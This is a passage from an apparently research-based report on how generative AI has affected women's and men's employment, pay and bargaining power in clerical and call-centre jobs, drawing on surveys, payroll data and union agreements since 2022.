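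The evidence is mixed on whether rules against using AI deter women more than men. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey experiment with 514 Norwegian university students in which women responded more strongly than men to a ban on ChatGPT. In Lean In's survey, 29% of women and 22% of men worried that others would see their use of AI as cheating. Yet among the Danish workers, men were more likely than women to say that their employer's restrictions or the need to keep data confidential stopped them from using ChatGPT. These results may be compatible, because someone who doesn't want to use ChatGPT may not notice that their employer forbids it.

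Some women may avoid AI because they object to its effects on society. Stephany and Duszynski studied 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024. The gap between women and men in frequent personal use was widest among people who worried about issues such as AI's effects on mental health and the environment. Among young people with good digital skills and strong concerns, the gap exceeded 45 points, though few respondents fell into this group. Stephany and Duszynski argue that these worries are a reasonable response to real harms rather than a lack of confidence. However, their main results concern personal use, and a secretary whose employer expects her to use AI has less freedom to refuse.

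Lack of time is a plausible explanation, but these surveys did not test it. Seo and Chung argue that women have fewer hours to learn new tools because they do more of the unpaid care. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people about both their care duties and their use of AI.

Women may also hold back from using AI because others judge them more harshly for it. Harvard Business Review's *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes a technology company where 41% of engineers had tried a new coding assistant after a year, but only 31% of female engineers had. It also reports a related experiment in which 1,026 engineers assessed the same piece of code and rated its writer 9% less competent if they believed the writer had used AI. LeadDev gives the penalty as 6% for men and 13% for women.

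The British organisation Code For Good Now found a similar difference in how people judged job applicants. It showed 1,000 adults the same AI-assisted CV, but half saw it under the name Emily Clarke and half under James Clarke. According to The Media Leader, people were twice as likely to doubt Emily's competence as James's. Fortune (2026) quotes one comment on her CV, "She can't even write a CV herself", and one on his, "He just needed a bit of help putting it together".

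The engineers' experiment is stronger evidence of an AI penalty, because it included code presented as written without AI. The reports of the CV study mention no such comparison, so people might have doubted Emily's competence even if she had written the CV herself. Not every experiment finds a larger penalty for women. The results concern engineers and job applicants, so they do not show how many clerical workers avoid AI for fear of such a penalty.

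No single explanation accounts for the gap between women's and men's use of AI at work. Henseke found that it remained after allowing for education, training, type of task and how much say people had in decisions at work.

### Does using AI make a job safer?

Using AI could protect a worker by raising her output, which gives her employer a reason to keep her. It could also show the employer which of her tasks a machine can do. Both can happen in the same office. Suppose ten clerks each process 100 invoices a day, and five of them start using AI and process 150 each. If the office still has only 1,000 invoices a day, it needs just eight clerks, the five who use AI and three of the others. The remaining two lose their jobs because their colleagues used AI, and women are more likely to be among them if they are less likely to use AI.

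Comparing users with non-users would therefore show only part of the effect. If using AI protects individuals, users should keep their jobs more often than similar colleagues who don't use it. If it helps employers cut jobs, employment in the occupation should fall most in the workplaces that use AI most. Testing both would require following workers and workplaces for several years, ideally after giving a randomly chosen group of them access to AI.

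None of these surveys did this, and simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. Danish workers who used ChatGPT already earned slightly more than their colleagues before its release. If they keep their jobs more often, it may be because their employers valued them more to begin with.

In Henseke's 2024 data, people who used AI were 13 percentage points more likely than similar non-users to say that technology had removed some of their tasks, and 10 points more likely to say that it had created new ones. But people whose jobs were already changing may have been quicker to take up AI, so Henseke tested whether exposed occupations changed more in countries where AI use was widespread, and found no clear effect on either outcome. Most users had only recently started using AI at the time. Losing some tasks also doesn't necessarily mean losing a job.

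Bick and colleagues found no clear link between AI adoption and employment across industries. Comparing industries could miss losses among clerical workers if the same industry hired more programmers or sales staff. In later research cited by Henseke, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours in exposed Danish occupations.

Workers seldom gave fear of losing their jobs as a reason to avoid generative AI. In the Danish survey, among those who expected ChatGPT to save them a lot of time but did not intend to use it, fewer than 9% said they feared becoming redundant or dependent on it. Customer service representatives were an exception.

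### AI that workers never touch

An employer can install a system that reads invoices or answers customers without any clerk using it. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators in this way, and learning to use the equipment would not have saved their jobs. A payroll clerk who uses a chatbot every day may still lose her job if her employer buys software that runs the payroll.

Surveys of workers largely miss such systems. Both Henseke and Bick et al. acknowledge that they count only AI that people know they are using. They also interviewed only employed people, so a clerk who had lost her job to an automated system and had not found another would not appear in their results.

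According to Bick and colleagues, surveys of firms in the European Union with at least ten employees found that 8% used some form of AI in 2021 and 20% in 2025. The surveys count software that automates workflows as well as tools that write text. They do not record how many workers each system replaced, or the sex of those workers.

Workers' use of AI is hard to separate from their employers' use, because the two tend to occur together. Henseke found a correlation of 0.86 between the share of workers who used AI and the share of firms that did, across 303 combinations of country and industry. If clerical jobs later disappear where many workers use AI, the cause could be the workers' own chatbots or systems their employers installed.

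Workers can also be affected by their colleagues' use of AI. A secretary whose manager uses AI to draft letters and arrange meetings may lose those tasks, whether or not she uses AI herself, just as earlier secretaries lost typing to managers with personal computers.

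## Employment of women and men in exposed jobs since 2022

Employment counts by occupation can reveal job losses that surveys of AI users miss. In the United States, these counts show that men's employment has grown faster than women's in occupations highly exposed to generative AI, and that employers have hired fewer young people into those occupations. Whether AI caused these changes is much less clear. Some exposed jobs began to weaken before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and young women have fallen behind young men even in jobs where AI can do little.

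### Growth by exposure, 2017–2026

In October 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026), a national comparison of women's and men's employment. It uses the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026, leaving out the pandemic years of 2020–22.

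Pew's researchers scored 480 occupations by how much generative AI could do or help with their important tasks. Scores run from 0 to 3.5, with 0 marking the least exposed occupation, though AI could still affect it. According to the news report *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), carpenters scored 0.80, home health aides 1.14, bank tellers 1.64 and accountants 3.09. The researchers compared men's and women's job growth within each occupation, then tested whether the difference changed with exposure.

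For each additional point of exposure, men's employment grew by 6.3% and women's by 0.2%. In the table, the figures for 0 and 3.5 are Pew's, and the others are calculated from those two by compounding.

| Exposure score | Growth in men's employment | Growth in women's employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| 1 | +1.1% | +0.1% |
| 2 | +7.5% | +0.2% |
| 3 | +14.3% | +0.4% |
| 3.5 | +17.8% | +0.5% |

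Nearly all of the widening gap comes from men. Men's employment growth differs by 22.7 percentage points between the two ends of the exposure scale, while women's differs by 0.6. In the least exposed occupations, those scoring below about 0.8, women's employment did better than men's.

On average, women's employment in exposed jobs stayed flat while men's grew in the same occupations. This could still be displacement, which can include hiring that never happened. But a language model can do the same tasks for male and female accountants, so the technology alone does not explain the difference in growth. Women may do different tasks from men with the same job title, work in different industries or, as Seo and Chung argue, have less secure contracts. Pew acknowledges that other developments also affected employment between the two periods.

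### Women and men without degrees

Employment fell among women without degrees, but the averages don't show this. The next table gives the change in employment for each additional point of exposure. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8%* | +0.7%* |

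At these rates, employment of women who did not go to college would grow about 18% less in an occupation scoring 3 than in one scoring 1.

The percentages for men apply to far fewer people. Adkins (2026), in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's*, notes that men without degrees mostly work in less exposed jobs such as truck driving, construction and moving freight, while women without degrees are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives. In an office occupation that employs 900 women and 100 men without degrees, a 9% fall in the number of women and a 9% rise in the number of men would mean 81 fewer women and 9 more men. Men have therefore not simply taken the jobs that women lost.

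Rising education levels may account for part of the decline. When a secretary with a high-school diploma retires and a college graduate replaces her, employment falls in the first row of the table and rises in the third, although the office has as many secretaries as before. But the same process should have reduced the number of men without degrees in exposed jobs, and that number grew.

### Payroll records of young workers

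Household surveys interview too few people to follow small groups from month to month, but payroll records make this possible. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American companies with more than 26 million employees in total. They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later.

Their main sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month, at companies with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists used GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They then compared the number of employees in each group and age band with the number in November 2022.

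They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there would have been 110 if employment had kept pace with the less exposed groups. There were 89, so:

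**Shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%**

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

Employers reduced the number of young workers in exposed occupations mainly by hiring fewer of them. More dismissals would probably have raised the rate at which young workers left these jobs, but that rate fell at least as much as in other occupations. AT&T also cut back on beginners when it automated its exchanges, but many experienced operators lost their jobs to dial service too. In the ADP records, the loss has so far fallen mostly on people who would otherwise have entered exposed occupations.

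Customer service representatives show the same split by age. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows their numbers falling among workers up to 30 and growing among older ones. In ADP's summary, also titled *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, the 33rd month in a row of year-over-year decline. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, it was down 2.6% from a year earlier in June and, according to ADP Research, 2.1% in July.

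Some of the detailed results from Brynjolfsson and colleagues concern clerical work more directly. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the difference extended to workers up to age 30. The economists suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, young people's employment also grew more slowly in the exposed ones, which include bank teller, file clerk, bookkeeping clerk and receptionist.

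### Young women compared with young men

In a short passage of the August revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that women's occupations are more exposed than men's at every age and that the main patterns are similar for both sexes. Young women's employment fell more steeply on average than young men's, which they consider "consistent with greater concentration in declining high-exposure roles". The dashboard's July 2026 release gives the rates for workers aged 22 to 25.

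| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in the most exposed group | 43.8% | 32.4% |
| Share working in the second-most exposed group | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Growth per year since November 2022, most exposed group | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Growth per year since November 2022, least exposed group | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Growth over the past year, most exposed group | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Growth over the past year, least exposed group | −3.6% | +1.1% |

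Since 2022, young women's employment has grown more slowly than young men's, by 2.0 percentage points a year in the jobs most exposed to AI and by 1.4 points in the least exposed, such as cleaning and manual labour. If AI were the main reason, the gap should be far smaller in the least exposed jobs.

Little of the difference between women and men depends on exposure. Among 1,000 women and 1,000 men aged 22 to 25, about 438 women and 324 men work in the most exposed jobs. At the rates in the table, employment in those jobs falls by about 20 women and 8 men in a year, a difference of 12. Roughly three of the 12 arise because more women than men work in those jobs. Another six arise if women's employment there grows 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than men's, as it does in the least exposed jobs. This leaves fewer than three that could reflect a stronger effect of exposure on women.

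Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, attributes most of young women's slower employment growth to the mix of jobs they hold. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab claims only that the mix explains most of the differences related to AI. Its figures suggest that the mix explains less than half of women's shortfall in total employment. Young women are about 15 percentage points more likely than young men to work in the two most exposed groups of jobs. Even if employment in those groups grew 5 points a year more slowly than elsewhere, the difference in mix would lower young women's overall growth by only about 0.8 points relative to young men's. The gap in growth between women and men at the same level of exposure is about twice that.

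Over the past year, the gap between young women and young men was wider in the least exposed jobs (4.7 points) than in the most exposed (2.3 points). The least exposed group has only 6.4% of the employees in the sample, so its figure for a single year may be erratic. But the comparison does not support the idea that AI is widening the gap between young women and young men in similarly exposed jobs.

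Nobody has yet established why young women's employment is growing more slowly at every level of exposure. Lichtenberg's list of possible reasons includes differences in education, industry and working hours, and the end of working from home.

### Whether the payroll sample is typical

The ADP sample contains too many large companies and manufacturers and too few shops, hotels and restaurants. It also has a larger share of people in exposed occupations than the country as a whole, especially among women.

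Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the ADP sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP sample and 2.2 points in the survey. The difference in the survey could be due to chance.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where growth in exposed and unexposed jobs differs by 23.1 and 21.3 points. Their results differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew 7.4 points more slowly than unexposed ones in the ADP sample but 24.5 points faster in the national survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of this discrepancy. Because these sectors employ many women, the ADP records may make employment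 in exposed jobs look worse than it is, particularly for women.

National job totals also look better for women than the ADP sample does. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that women held 298,000 more American payroll jobs in February 2026 than in February 2025, while men held 142,000 fewer. Any displacement of women from exposed work has therefore been too small to outweigh their gains elsewhere, though the women who lost office jobs may not be the ones who found the new jobs.

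### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

If language models caused the decline in exposed jobs, the decline should have begun after employers could use the models. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues tested this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), using monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. For 22 broad occupation groups in each state, they estimated the chance that a worker would be claiming benefits.

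People in exposed occupations normally have a lower risk of unemployment than people in jobs such as construction. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Unemployment risk in office and administrative support, the group that includes most clerical workers, rose substantially between 2022 and 2025, but the increase also began before ChatGPT's release and levelled off or reversed afterwards.

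Frank and colleagues point to interest rates as a more likely cause. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, and the risk in exposed occupations followed them closely. ChatGPT's release seemed to have had a large effect in a model that left out interest rates, but the effect almost disappeared when the researchers included them.

Unemployment insurance claims, however, come from people who have lost a job and qualify for benefits, so they don't include young women who can't get hired by an office in the first place. Frank and colleagues could be right about unemployment among established workers even if AI has reduced the hiring of beginners.

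Interest rates explain less for beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points more slowly in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, whether or not they adjusted for interest rates. Some work that depends heavily on interest rates, such as construction, has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. A Census Bureau study by Lee Tucker, cited in Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026), found a 12.4% relative decline in the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

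The pandemic also explains some of the decline in exposed occupations. They grew quickly in 2020, when many office staff could work from home, and later lost those gains. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that exposed young workers gained about 13 points on others between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. By late 2022, the first 13 points of that fall had brought them back to where they started. The remaining 17 points came later, when a return to normal should have been over.

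Education is the hardest factor to separate from AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the 18-point gap to 9 points. If the pandemic harmed students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, 9 points is the better estimate. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, because language models are good at the written knowledge that universities teach.

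Studies of new graduates disagree as well. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among graduates with the most exposed degrees, employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Frank and colleagues found that graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT's release. After the release, however, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models handle had shorter job searches. The type of degree and the content of its courses may affect graduates' job prospects differently. These results do not compare women with men.

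### The older decline in clerical jobs

Pew's first period, 2017–19, is several years before ChatGPT, and American clerical employment has fallen by an average of nearly 1% a year since 2007. The midpoints of Pew's two periods are about six years apart, so at that average rate clerical employment would have fallen by around 6% between them even without ChatGPT.

Men's office employment was rising relative to women's long before language models, so some of the gap Pew found may reflect that older trend. Repeating the calculation for two earlier periods, such as 2011–13 and 2017–19, would help test this. If the gap was just as wide then, generative AI could hardly be its main cause.

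The economist Stefania Albanesi and her co-authors studied 16 European countries from 2011 to 2019 and found that women's share of employment rose, on average, in occupations more exposed to AI. The data end before ChatGPT's release, so the result concerns only older kinds of AI.

### Whether jobs declined where people use AI

A stronger test of AI's effect is whether employment fell most in the occupations, places and companies that use AI most. The evidence from occupations mostly suggests that it did. Using Anthropic's records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed tasks to Claude, but not where they mostly worked with it. Among workers over 40, employment tended to grow faster where people worked with Claude. Interest rates seem unlikely to produce this pattern.

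Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the fall was smallest in the states that use it least. States with many Claude users also tend to have many technology companies, so they may differ in other ways.

Evidence from individual companies is mixed. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American companies that adopted AI compared with those that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. In newer Danish research, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged them to use AI.

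Denmark has unusually complete employment records, so the Danish result is a serious objection to the view that AI caused the decline, but it is not conclusive. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is different from installing software that replaces them, and a company that expects AI to improve may stop hiring before its staff use it much. Companies that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring, which weakens both the Danish and the American results.

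Remote work complicates the comparison further, because most jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, and managers may prefer not to train beginners remotely. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the decline in junior hiring in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with the ADP records and found that exposure still predicted a decline. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

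Employers can also change what a job involves without changing how many people do it. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job became less exposed. A shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the change, and new task lists within the same kind of job accounted for 39%. The rest was due to the two together. An employer might, for instance, still advertise for a receptionist but ask for more face-to-face work and less typing, which would not change the employment figures.

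### Unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory compared workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with workers who had none, and found no clear difference in how their unemployment rates had changed. But their method could probably detect only a difference of about one percentage point or more.

Meng and Chen repeated the comparison for November 2022 to January 2026. Unemployment in the exposed group rose by 0.21 percentage points relative to the unexposed group, with a margin of error from −0.15 to +0.58. The relative rise was 0.31 points over an equally long period starting in November 2015, so a change of this size can occur without generative AI.

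The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the past three years among both young graduates and young people without degrees. Those without degrees are much less likely to have exposed jobs, and the institute concludes that AI probably did not cause the rise. A general slowdown in hiring would fit these figures better, since it harms anyone looking for a first job.

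Unemployment figures can miss displaced women, however, because they count only jobless people who are looking for work. Many of the older telephone operators who stopped working after dial service arrived would not have counted as unemployed. A bookkeeper who retires early or takes a lower-paid job in a shop does not raise the unemployment rate either.

### What "no clear effect" leaves open

Most studies that compare employment across all age groups find no clear effect of AI exposure. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and employment in the Current Population Survey. AI may have eliminated few jobs, or the data may be too imprecise to show the losses. Meng and Chen tried to estimate how large the losses could be without showing up in these studies.

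They started with the time that AI saves. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and they reported that it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. Each hour spent with AI therefore saved about 0.36 hours. Meng and Chen then asked what would happen if employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, which they call full conversion. Their model is:

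**Change in log employment = −q × share of working time spent with AI**

For small changes, employment falls by *q*% for every 1% of working time spent with AI. If *q* is 0, AI eliminates no jobs. Full conversion corresponds to a *q* of 0.36.

Meng and Chen reconstructed the Budget Lab's comparison for the period from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, with a margin of error from 5.0% less to 7.6% more. The lower limit corresponds to a *q* of 0.39, which is above 0.36, so the data do not rule out full conversion.

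Suppose 1,000 clerks spend a tenth of their time using AI, and this saves 3.6% of their hours. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, about 36 jobs would go. A study as precise as this one could rule out only losses of more than about 39 jobs, so it could report no clear effect even if all 36 had gone.

The best estimate was a slight gain for exposed occupations, so this does not mean that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also narrow. Removing an earlier trend lowered the upper limit to between 0.37 and 0.39, depending on the years used to measure the trend, while another version of the comparison gave 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. An earlier calculation had excluded full conversion in one case, but Meng and Chen could no longer exclude it when they ran more simulations.

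The calculation assumes that the time people spend using AI is proportional to their occupation's observed exposure, and that all occupations respond to AI in the same way. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they made some of their choices after seeing the results. Their measure of AI time comes from workers, so it leaves out AI systems that run without them. Those systems could eliminate more jobs than workers' time savings suggest.

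Danish data allow a tighter limit. Meng and Chen estimate that job losses in Denmark could amount to at most 34–36% of the time AI saved, or 40–43% under a different assumption about how much employers' encouragement raises AI use. They assume that only young workers lost jobs and that everyone who uses AI because of this encouragement saves as much time as the average user.

### How much data a test by sex would need

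Meng and Chen did not estimate losses for women and men separately. Doing so takes much more data than a single estimate for everyone. Suppose a survey gives an estimate for all workers with a standard error of σ, a measure of its likely random error. If women and men each make up half of the sample, the variance of each sex's estimate is 2σ². The variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances, so:

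**Standard error of the gap between women and men = √(2σ² + 2σ²) = 2σ**

Random error in a survey shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Researchers would therefore need four times as many people to measure the gap as precisely as the overall effect.

The gap between women and men may also be smaller than the overall effect. In Meng and Chen's version of the Budget Lab comparison, employment in exposed occupations would fall by about 4.6% relative to others if employers turned all the saved time into job cuts. If they did so for women but turned only half of men's saved time into job cuts, women would lose 4.6% of these jobs and men 2.3%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The margin of error implies a standard error of about 3.2 points for all workers and so 6.4 for the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap, the standard error would have to fall to about 0.8, an eighth of its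 present size, which would take roughly 60 times as much data.

This is only a rough guide. Comparing women and men within the same occupation, as Pew did, removes changes that affect both sexes equally, so it requires a smaller sample. But much of the uncertainty comes from occupations growing or shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI, and interviewing more people would not reduce it. Many of the exposed women work in a handful of clerical occupations, so if one large bank closes branches, the loss of tellers could look like an effect of AI on women.

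Only payroll or tax records cover enough people for such a test. The ADP records are large enough to divide by sex, age and exposure, but they come from selected companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal would be frequent records of every worker in the country, with ages and occupations. To compare women with men, those records would also need to show each worker's sex, contract type and reason for leaving a job, such as dismissal, resignation or retirement, as well as which employers had installed AI systems and when.

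## Pay and bargaining power in clerical and call-centre work since 2022

Generative AI can weaken clerical workers' bargaining power without eliminating their jobs. Clerical pay shows no clear sign of this so far, but few researchers have studied it. There is more evidence on what unions in call centres and banks have won, though much of it comes from the unions themselves.

### Pay in exposed clerical jobs

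In the United States, pay in several clerical occupations highly exposed to generative AI roughly kept up with prices between May 2022 and May 2024, the period in which ChatGPT was released. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay rose by 13% for customer service representatives, from $18.16 to $20.59 an hour, and by about 8% for secretaries and 7% for bookkeeping clerks. Median pay across all occupations and consumer prices both rose by 7%.

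These figures cannot show what clerks would have earned without AI. Each estimate also combines three years of surveys, so it responds slowly to recent changes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen likewise found in payroll data that employers had adjusted the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI more than their pay.

As with bookkeepers' wages, average pay can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If an office has eight experienced clerks on $24 an hour and two beginners on $18, its average rises by 5% when the beginners leave and nobody replaces them.

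### Who belongs to a union

In 2024, 9.5% of female employees and 10.2% of male employees in the United States belonged to a union. The rates for women and men were about 25% and 20% in Britain, and about 14% and 12% in Australia, where membership had peaked at 40% in 1992, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

None of these figures separate women in clerical jobs from other women, many of whom are teachers or nurses. About 9% of Americans in office and administrative support jobs belong to a union. That group includes postal workers, who are highly unionised, so the rate among secretaries and receptionists in private companies must be lower. Overall, 32% of American government employees belong to a union, compared with 6% of private-sector employees.

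Some call-centre workers are still joining unions. In September 2026, 750 staff at the Canadian airline WestJet's call centre in Calgary voted 89% in favour of joining Unifor, according to the union (Unifor, 2026). Their main concern was outsourcing rather than AI.

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) argues that union membership already protects jobs. CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology* reports that AT&T employees without a union were three times as likely to lose their jobs as those with one. But the non-union group includes managers, software developers and personnel staff, while many union members repair lines or install equipment. The difference may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs AT&T cut rather than the union's influence.

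### When software helps beginners most

The best-known evidence from customer support comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for an American software company. The company gave agents access at different times to a tool that suggested replies, so the economists could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

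Agents with the tool solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. Agents with two months' experience and the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. The tool had learned from past chats which replies worked well, so it gave beginners access to some of the best agents' methods.

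The study measured productivity, not the effect on wages. An invented call centre shows why pay could move either way.

| | Beginner | Experienced agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $18 | $24 |
| Problems solved per hour, without AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Labour cost per problem, without AI | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| Problems solved per hour, with AI | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Labour cost per problem, with AI | $6.92 | $8.00 |

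The experienced agent is worth her higher pay without AI, but AI makes the beginner the cheaper hire. If beginners are easy to find, the employer can replace experienced agents who won't accept about $20.77 an hour. If beginners are scarce, employers may compete for them by raising their pay to as much as $20.80. The inventory clerks Autor and Thompson studied resemble the first case, because their pay fell after computers took over the tasks that had required training.

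Experienced agents may also be training the software that reduces the value of their skills. Seo and Chung argue that such work turns a profession's expertise into data and could lower its pay. The agents in the customer-support study received no extra pay when the tool used their chats to help others.

The number of young customer service representatives in the United States has fallen, although employers might be expected to hire more beginners if AI helps them most. One possible reason is that many companies also use chatbots to answer customers directly. These handle the simple enquiries on which beginners used to learn and leave the harder ones to experienced staff, who could then become harder to replace, at least until the software can handle difficult enquiries too.

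### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

Australia's largest bank, Commonwealth Bank, announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was reducing the number of calls. Staff told the Finance Sector Union that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

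The bank reversed the decision in August, before any ruling. It told Information Age that it had been wrong to conclude it no longer needed the 45 jobs (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). The employees could stay or take a payment to leave.

The union had a strong case because the software did not yet work well enough to replace the staff. If calls had fallen as expected, delaying the cuts would have cost the bank far more. The dispute therefore shows that a union can expose a premature decision, but not that it can save jobs when the technology works.

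The bank and the union have since negotiated a new agreement, and staff were due to vote on it between 12 and 17 November 2026. According to the Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank* (2026), the agreement would set up an AI committee and add a provision on retraining and support during workforce changes. The union had also demanded a ban on forced redundancies caused by AI, but does not list one among its gains.

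### What AI clauses require

A union can bargain over whether and how an employer introduces AI, or only over the consequences for staff. CWA's *Identifying and Addressing AI in the Workplace* (2026) calls these "decisional" and "effects" bargaining, and notes that a union's existing contract partly determines which it can demand. Decisional bargaining gives workers far more power because they can object before the employer has bought the system.

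The table compares clauses from several recent agreements. It draws on CWA's *It's in Your Contract*, Partnership on AI's *How banking sector workers in Ireland won AI protections*, Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard* and St. Pierre's *3,000 United Steelworkers members reach new contract with TELUS* (2026). A dash means these sources mention no case of workers using the clause.

| Employer | Main requirements | Use so far |
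|---|---|---|
| Bank of Ireland, 2025 | Retraining before layoffs, no use of AI in employment decisions | – |
| Cbus, Australian pension fund | Consultation about AI, with five extra days if it affects a role | – |
| Frontier, California telephone company, 2025 | A set procedure for dealing with new AI tools | – |
| Microsoft, unionised staff | Notice to the union when AI affects members' work | – |
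| TELUS, Canadian telephone company, 2026 | Stronger job protection when work moves, limits on GPS tracking | New contract starts in 2027 |
| POLITICO, American news company | Safeguards before the company introduces AI | Union won at arbitration |

POLITICO's journalists do very different work from clerks, but their case shows that an arbitrator can enforce an AI clause. The company introduced AI tools without following the safeguards it had agreed to. Rules about notice and procedure are easier to enforce than a general promise to put retraining first, because a company can say it considered retraining and found it impractical. Partnership on AI also concludes that agreements based on broad principles need strong enforcement.

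Most of these clauses protect current employees. A company can retrain all its staff and still stop hiring, which would harm later entrants, who have lost the most according to the American payroll records.

Verizon's 2026 contracts with CWA do more for new workers. The company must hire at least 280 people for its call centres in the Mid-Atlantic states, according to CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2026), and another 280 in New York and New England, according to CWA District 1's *2026 Contract Extension Between CWA and Verizon* (2026). The total number of call-centre jobs could still fall if more workers leave than Verizon hires.

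The contracts also guarantee union members a share of customers' calls, which in the Mid-Atlantic states will rise to 73% of sales and service calls by 2029. The guarantee seems designed to limit outsourcing, and the union's summaries list no clause on AI. At 73%, union members would answer 730,000 of every million calls. If a bot took 400,000 of the million and Verizon applied the 73% only to the rest, union members would answer 438,000, or 40% fewer, and Verizon would still meet the guarantee.

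This could soon matter. Eight months after the union announced the deal, Fortune published an interview titled *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much of its customer service* (2026).

Workers covered by these contracts have still won raises. Verizon's total 17.62% over five annual increases, or about 3.3% a year, and TELUS's total 12.25% over nearly five years. Both contracts also cover technicians, so the raises may reflect the technicians' bargaining power more than that of call-centre staff.

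In public administration, New York State protected its employees through legislation instead of a contract. A law signed in December 2024 bars state agencies from using AI in ways that cause current employees to lose jobs, hours or pay. Public-service unions are stronger than most, but they depend on governments that can change the rules. According to the CWA summaries, the federal government has undermined union contracts and weakened the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union rights in private companies.

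### AI that monitors office workers

In the 1980s, employers could count a typist's keystrokes, but somebody had to listen to a call to judge it. If an agent takes 250 calls a week and her supervisor reviews two, she knows almost nobody hears the rest. Speech-recognition software can now transcribe all 250, and a language model can score each one for politeness, accuracy or keeping to a script.

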